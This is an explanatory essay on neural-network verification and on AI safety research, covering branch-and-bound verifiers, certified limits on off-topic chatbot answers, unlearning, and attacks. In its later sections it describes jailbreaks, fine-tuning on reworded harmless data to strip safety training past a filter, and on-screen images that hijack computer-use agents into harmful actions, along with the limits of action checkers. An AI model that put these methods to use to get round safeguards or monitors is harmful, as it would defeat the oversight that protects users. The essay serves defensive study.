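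Suppose we want to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 is positive for every x from −1 to 1. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so f(x) is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove that f(x) is positive, and lower than it needs to be, because −x is −1 only when x is 1, and then ReLU(x) is 1 rather than 0.

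Now split the range at x = 0:

- From −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so f(x) = −x + 0.5. Since −x is never negative here, f(x) is at least 0.5.
- From 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x, so f(x) = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5.

The function is therefore at least 0.5 on both halves, and two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs. The bound on the second half requires replacing ReLU(x) with x first. Interval arithmetic on the original expression would still treat the two terms as unrelated and give −0.5 there.

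A tighter bound would have made the split unnecessary. ReLU(x) − x is never negative, so f(x) is at least 0.5 everywhere. Verification programs find such bounds by solving a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to a list of inequalities. These bounds are tighter than interval bounds but take longer to compute, so the designer has to choose between a few slow steps and many fast ones.

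Bunel and colleagues showed that two existing verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, were both forms of branch and bound, which made their weaknesses easier to see. Their best version of the method recalculated its bounds after every split and used quick estimates to choose the most promising split. They tested it on 188 properties of a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Reluplex settled 149 of them within two hours each. The new program settled 185 within one hour, and matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. It spent six times as long on each part of the problem (1.81 seconds against 0.30) but had far fewer parts to examine.

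Some of the speed-up may come from the tools rather than the idea, as the researchers warned in the 2020 journal version. The new program used Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, while Reluplex used a free one that may be slower. But even with the same solver, smarter splitting cut the number of parts by a factor of about ten on a sample of 20 properties.

The aircraft network has only five inputs. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784, and splitting the range of one pixel at a time is ineffective. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the journal version, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), with Torr as fourth of six authors, split on the ReLUs instead. Their program estimates how much splitting on each undecided unit would improve the bound, and can score all the units in a single backward pass. They tested it on a digit-reading network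 with 4,804 units, which other researchers had trained to be easier to verify. Reluplex and Planet could not settle even the easy properties within 100 seconds. The new program clearly beat the strongest general-purpose alternative on this network, though it fell slightly behind on the hardest problems for a smaller one.

Solving linear programs was the bottleneck. Each one took more than two seconds on the larger network, so fewer than 1,800 could be solved in an hour. Bunel and colleagues suggested using graphics processors to compute bounds faster, and later researchers did. *Fast and Complete* (2020) already called branch and bound widely adopted for verifying networks. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes a successor that handles many branches at once on graphics processors, and says that a state-of-the-art verifier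 uses the same framework.

### Accuracy, realism and scale

Robust training makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. When de Jorge and colleagues trained a network with N-FGSM for a budget of 2/255, it classified 91.5 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training for 16/255 reduced this to 63.2 percent, so the network got more than a third of them wrong. Ten-step training, which takes more computation, reduced accuracy by about as much, so the drop was not caused by N-FGSM's use of a single step.

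Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained networks with different settings of a parameter that balances the two. Raising it increased robustness and reduced ordinary accuracy in both designs he tried. He also reported a training method that improved both robustness and accuracy over earlier methods. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from imperfect training, but these results give no reason to expect the trade-off to disappear.

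Another objection is that real attackers don't work this way. To adjust every pixel by a chosen amount, an attacker needs control of the image between the camera and the network, and somebody with that much access to a car has easier ways to crash it. An attacker outside the car has to alter a physical object, which is harder. In an experiment cited by Arnab and colleagues, a doctored traffic sign designed from a photograph taken half a metre away fooled a detector at that distance but not at 1.5 metres, while one designed from a photograph taken at 1.5 metres fooled it at that distance but not at half a metre.

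This is a good reason not to treat robust accuracy as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed on the road. It is a weaker reason to ignore the problem, because an attacker can design a perturbation for several distances at once, much as Arnab and colleagues did for Deeplab's three image sizes. Small perturbations are also a useful minimum test, because we have little reason to trust a network under larger changes if it fails when its input has barely changed.

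Researchers can verify properties other than robustness to pixel noise. The aircraft properties, for example, describe encounters between planes, so a proof covers situations that a pilot could recognise. This is harder with images because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a cyclist. Robey's thesis covers part of this problem, with chapters on training for natural changes in the data and on certifying networks against shifts in real-world conditions.

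The hardest objection to answer is that verification scales poorly to large networks. In the longer version of their study, Arnab and colleagues said that formal verification could not handle the segmentation networks they attacked, one of which, Dilated-Net, has about 128 million parameters. Faster hardware helps, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time needed can still grow extremely quickly as units are added. If a verifier of this kind runs out of time, it returns no answer rather than a false assurance. Developers can also verify a small network that makes one critical decision, or train a network to be easier to verify, as with the digit reader. Neither approach verifies a large network that already exists. Researchers were still studying how small perturbations affect image networks in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared.

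## What does robustness mean for language models and AI agents?

An image classifier is robust if its label stays the same whenever an attacker changes the pixels by no more than a set amount. This definition doesn't suit a chatbot. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a small change to a text may be important. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small, because they can type whatever they like.

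A language model's output is also harder to judge. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the probabilities of all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, explains why certificates for classifiers are poorly suited to this kind of output. They guarantee that the output won't change, but changing an answer's first word from "You" to "To" may not affect whether the answer is harmful.

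Harm also depends on context. A detailed description of a software flaw helps a security team fix it and an attacker exploit it. For an AI agent, the context includes the state of the computer. Deleting a folder is routine if it's backed up but may be disastrous if it isn't.

### Certifying the subject of an answer

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) put an upper bound on the probability that a model gives a forbidden answer, whatever the prompt. Torr was the eighth of nine authors, and his Turing fellowship helped fund the work.

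Their example is a health advice chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud but offers a five-point plan when the user adds a string of odd characters to the same request. This is a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safety training.

The proposed defence, VALID, combines a large general-purpose model with a small "guide" model, which the developer trains only on the permitted subject. It works as follows:

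1. The main model writes an answer to the user's prompt.
2. The guide calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer. It receives only the answer, so the prompt can't influence it directly.
3. If the answer is much more likely under the main model than under the guide, the system discards it and the main model tries again.
4. After a set number of failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

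The system accepts an answer if

L(y|x) / G(y) ≤ 2^(kN)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and N the number of tokens in the answer. L(y|x) is the probability that the main model answers x with y, and G(y) is the probability that the guide assigns to y. The developer chooses k, which sets how far the two probabilities may differ per token. Without N in the formula, the system would reject long answers too readily, because small differences multiply with each token.

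The resulting guarantee is

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y), for every prompt x

where M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system gives answer y, and T is the maximum number of attempts. The proof is short. On any attempt, the system either rejects y, in which case the user never sees it, or accepts it. It accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of producing and accepting y on one attempt can't exceed that number. Adding up T attempts gives the bound. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no jailbreak can raise it.

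The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose k = 2 and T = 1. This value of k lets an answer be, on average, up to four times as likely per token under the main model as under the guide. The chatbot considers two answers of ten tokens each.

| | Health answer | Tax-fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guide's probability for each token | 0.2 | 0.01 |
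| Ratio per token (limit 4) | 2.5 | 50 |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| Bound on the whole answer, for any prompt | (4 × 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 | (4 × 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |

The bound on the health answer is loose, as it should be, because the developer wants the system to be free to give it. If an attacker finds a prompt that raises the main model's probability for the tax-fraud answer to 0.99 per token, the ratio rises to 99 and the system still rejects the answer. To get it accepted, the attacker would have to *lower* the main model's probability to 0.04 per token, and the model would then write that answer only about once in 100 trillion attempts.

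### What the guarantee costs in good answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system used Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and a guide with 184 million. Training the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors. As forbidden answers, they used replies to general-knowledge questions on other subjects.

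They set k so that each system rejected 10 percent of good answers. In all three subjects, 95 percent of the off-topic answers then had a bound below one in ten billion.

A "domain certificate" is stricter because the same limit must hold for every forbidden answer. The medical system had to reject 15 percent of good answers to get this limit down to one in 100,000. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent on PubMedQA, a test of medical question answering. The score fell to 66.7 percent with a limit of one in 100,000 and to 47.7 percent with a limit of one in ten billion, about a third below the unrestricted model's score.

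Letting the main model try up to five times made the bound only five times looser and, at most settings, roughly halved the number of good answers rejected. This seems a good trade-off for a developer who has the extra computing power.

Small specialised models perform badly, so the guide does not answer the questions itself, although that would be simpler because it was not trained on tax fraud. On an artificial sorting task, a small model trained only on the permitted material produced valid results 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the larger general model.

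### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. The total chance of a forbidden answer is the sum of all these answers' probabilities, and there can be a vast number of them, such as all the ways to explain tax fraud. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate this sum, so they use the worst single answer instead.

This weakens one of their examples, a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from a forbidden set per year. They recommend a limit of about one in a billion. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any *particular* forbidden answer would appear less than once a year on average. But if the set contained 1,000 answers, each exactly at the limit, the certificate would allow about 315 forbidden answers a year.

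Nobody can list all the forbidden answers, so the researchers checked the domain certificate on a finite sample. An answer outside the sample still has its own proved bound, but that bound may be weaker than the certificate's stated limit. They also removed some ambiguous replies from the medical test and focused on answers of at least ten tokens, because a phrase such as "10 million people every year" could be about a disease or a city.

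VALID's largest gap is harmful answers within the permitted subject. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" are both medical answers, and a small guide model may assign both a high probability. Emde and colleagues say the guide probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings in most cases, so VALID can stop a model from answering on other subjects but can't align it with its developer's values. The guide also doesn't see the user's question. In their example, a tax chatbot may correctly say "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, and the guide may accept the same reply to a question about how often to shower.

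VALID is therefore most useful for a narrow service whose worst failures are off-topic answers. A medical chatbot's dangerous mistakes are mostly medical, so its developer would need other evidence about those.

### Losing safety through fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. This changes the model's parameters and can undo its earlier safety training. *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024; Torr is third of five authors) studies companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its parameters. Such a company can screen a customer's examples for harmful content before training on them.

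Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless, open-ended instructions could make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. Eiras and colleagues instead used seven collections of questions with definite answers, such as multiple-choice and mathematics problems. After ordinary fine-tuning on these collections, Llama-2 7B, the Meta model used in most of their experiments, still complied with none of the requests in one set of harmful instructions. In earlier experiments under the same conditions, two open-ended collections had raised compliance to 16.1 and 12.1 percent.

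A dishonest customer could reword the same harmless examples to encourage obedience. The rewording made the model substantially more dangerous with six of the seven collections, although an automatic filter flagged at most 0.61 percent of the examples in any of them. GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, was also vulnerable. After fine-tuning on reworded examples from one collection, it complied with 28 to 56 percent of the harmful instructions, depending on the rewording.

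Developers usually respond by mixing in examples of a model refusing harmful requests. But if these look very different from the customer's examples, the model may learn to refuse in one format and obey in the other. The researchers' method, Paraphrase, uses another language model to rewrite the refusals in the customer's format. When rewritten refusals made up 10 percent of the mix, GPT-3.5's compliance fell to zero for all the rewordings tested. With ordinary refusals, it reached 24 percent for one rewording. Llama-2's compliance usually stayed below 5 percent even when rewritten refusals made up only 1 percent of the mix.

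Paraphrase made the model refuse more harmless questions than the other remedies did, although fewer than the original Llama-2, which refused 78 percent of a set of innocent questions such as "How do I shoot a photo?" An attacker might also write examples that sabotage the rewriting, a problem Eiras and colleagues left for later work. Both models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, a company can't judge a fine-tuning request just by checking each example for harmful content. It also has to test the finished model, which nobody can require when the model is open-weight.

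### Deleting dangerous knowledge

A model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't explain how to make one, even if it is jailbroken. Machine unlearning tries to do this by changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning can't be a complete solution. Torr is one of the paper's 19 authors, though its statement of contributions doesn't mention him.

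The argument depends on the difference between knowledge and capability. A person's address is knowledge, and a developer can at least identify the training documents that contain it. Breaking into a computer is a capability that combines programming, networking and general reasoning, most of which the developer wants to keep. A model that has unlearned examples of break-ins may be able to work out the method again from what remains. Barez and colleagues therefore consider unlearning most promising for privacy, where the aim is to remove specific data.

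Deleting more of a model's knowledge would do more damage. Defenders need to understand software flaws, and a model that no longer recognises these flaws may introduce them into code it writes. Knowledge of different subjects also overlaps inside a network, so removing one subject can damage others in ways that are hard to predict.

Many current unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. One trains the model to turn its internal representation of a dangerous subject into random noise, which disrupts its answers but may leave much of the knowledge in place. Several studies cited by Barez and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge, sometimes even when the training data were harmless and unrelated. Other researchers have recovered it by examining a model's internal workings. This is a particular problem for open-weight models because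 users can both fine-tune them and examine their internal workings.

These results also show why it is hard to check whether unlearning has worked. A model that fails a chemistry test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped showing it when asked that way. An evaluator would need to rephrase the questions, attack the model, retrain it, and test whether it can reach the same result indirectly. If the knowledge still didn't appear, that would be good evidence that it was gone, but not proof.

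The evidence for relearning is stronger than for some of the paper's other warnings. For example, Barez and colleagues say a model may develop new routes to dangerous substances after unlearning, but they report no experiment of their own that shows this. Their more modest conclusion, that developers should use unlearning alongside other safeguards, is well supported. Even imperfect deletion could stop a casual user who doesn't know how to retrain a model.

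### Images that hijack agents

Small perturbations matter again when an agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues showed in *MIP against Agent* (2025) that a subtly altered picture on the screen could make an agent abandon its task and carry out an attacker's instructions. They placed the picture in a desktop background or a social media post, where it covered about a seventh of the screen and looked harmless to a person. Torr was the fourth of the paper's six authors.

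The researchers tested whether pictures could make agents in a simulated Windows environment take two harmful actions: using up the computer's memory and opening a pornographic website. Pictures designed for a range of tasks and screens also worked on new ones. They worked every time when the agent always chose its most probable output, and 75 to 90 percent of the time at the most random setting. They worked less often, between 38 and 67 percent of the time, when the agent started from an empty desktop, found the website itself and came across the picture in an unfamiliar feed.

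One picture worked against all three versions of the Llama 3.2 model that the researchers had designed it for, but failed against a fourth. The researchers also needed access to the models' parameters for the attack, so agents built on open-weight models are the most exposed. But Aichberger and colleagues point out that if hundreds of millions of people used agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

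The practical obstacles to fooling a car's camera mostly disappear here, because anyone can post a picture online and a screenshot captures it without any change in distance, lighting or angle.

Text can mislead agents too, so removing their access to images doesn't eliminate the problem. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), by Karolina Korgul, Torr and eight others, tests whether agents can be persuaded to leave their assigned task. It uses copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and gives the agents a structured text description of each page rather than a screenshot.

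Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that sees only the user's request and the agent's next action. A malicious picture could not influence the checker directly, but the checker would also lack information it needs. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) of the University of California, Santa Cruz, show how much can depend on the state of the computer. They took ordinary computer tasks and kept the instructions the same but changed the environment so that an agent could complete the task and still cause harm. Every task also had a safe solution.

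They separately tested checkers that could see the screen, using 324 proposed actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best checker was right 79.9 percent of the time, and performance dropped substantially on actions from the altered tasks. At 80 percent accuracy, a checker would misjudge about four actions in a 20-action task, either interrupting harmless work or letting something dangerous through. A developer could require approval from both a checker that sees the screen and one that doesn't. This would make it harder for a malicious picture to succeed, but the second checker couldn't catch a danger visible only on the screen if the first missed it.
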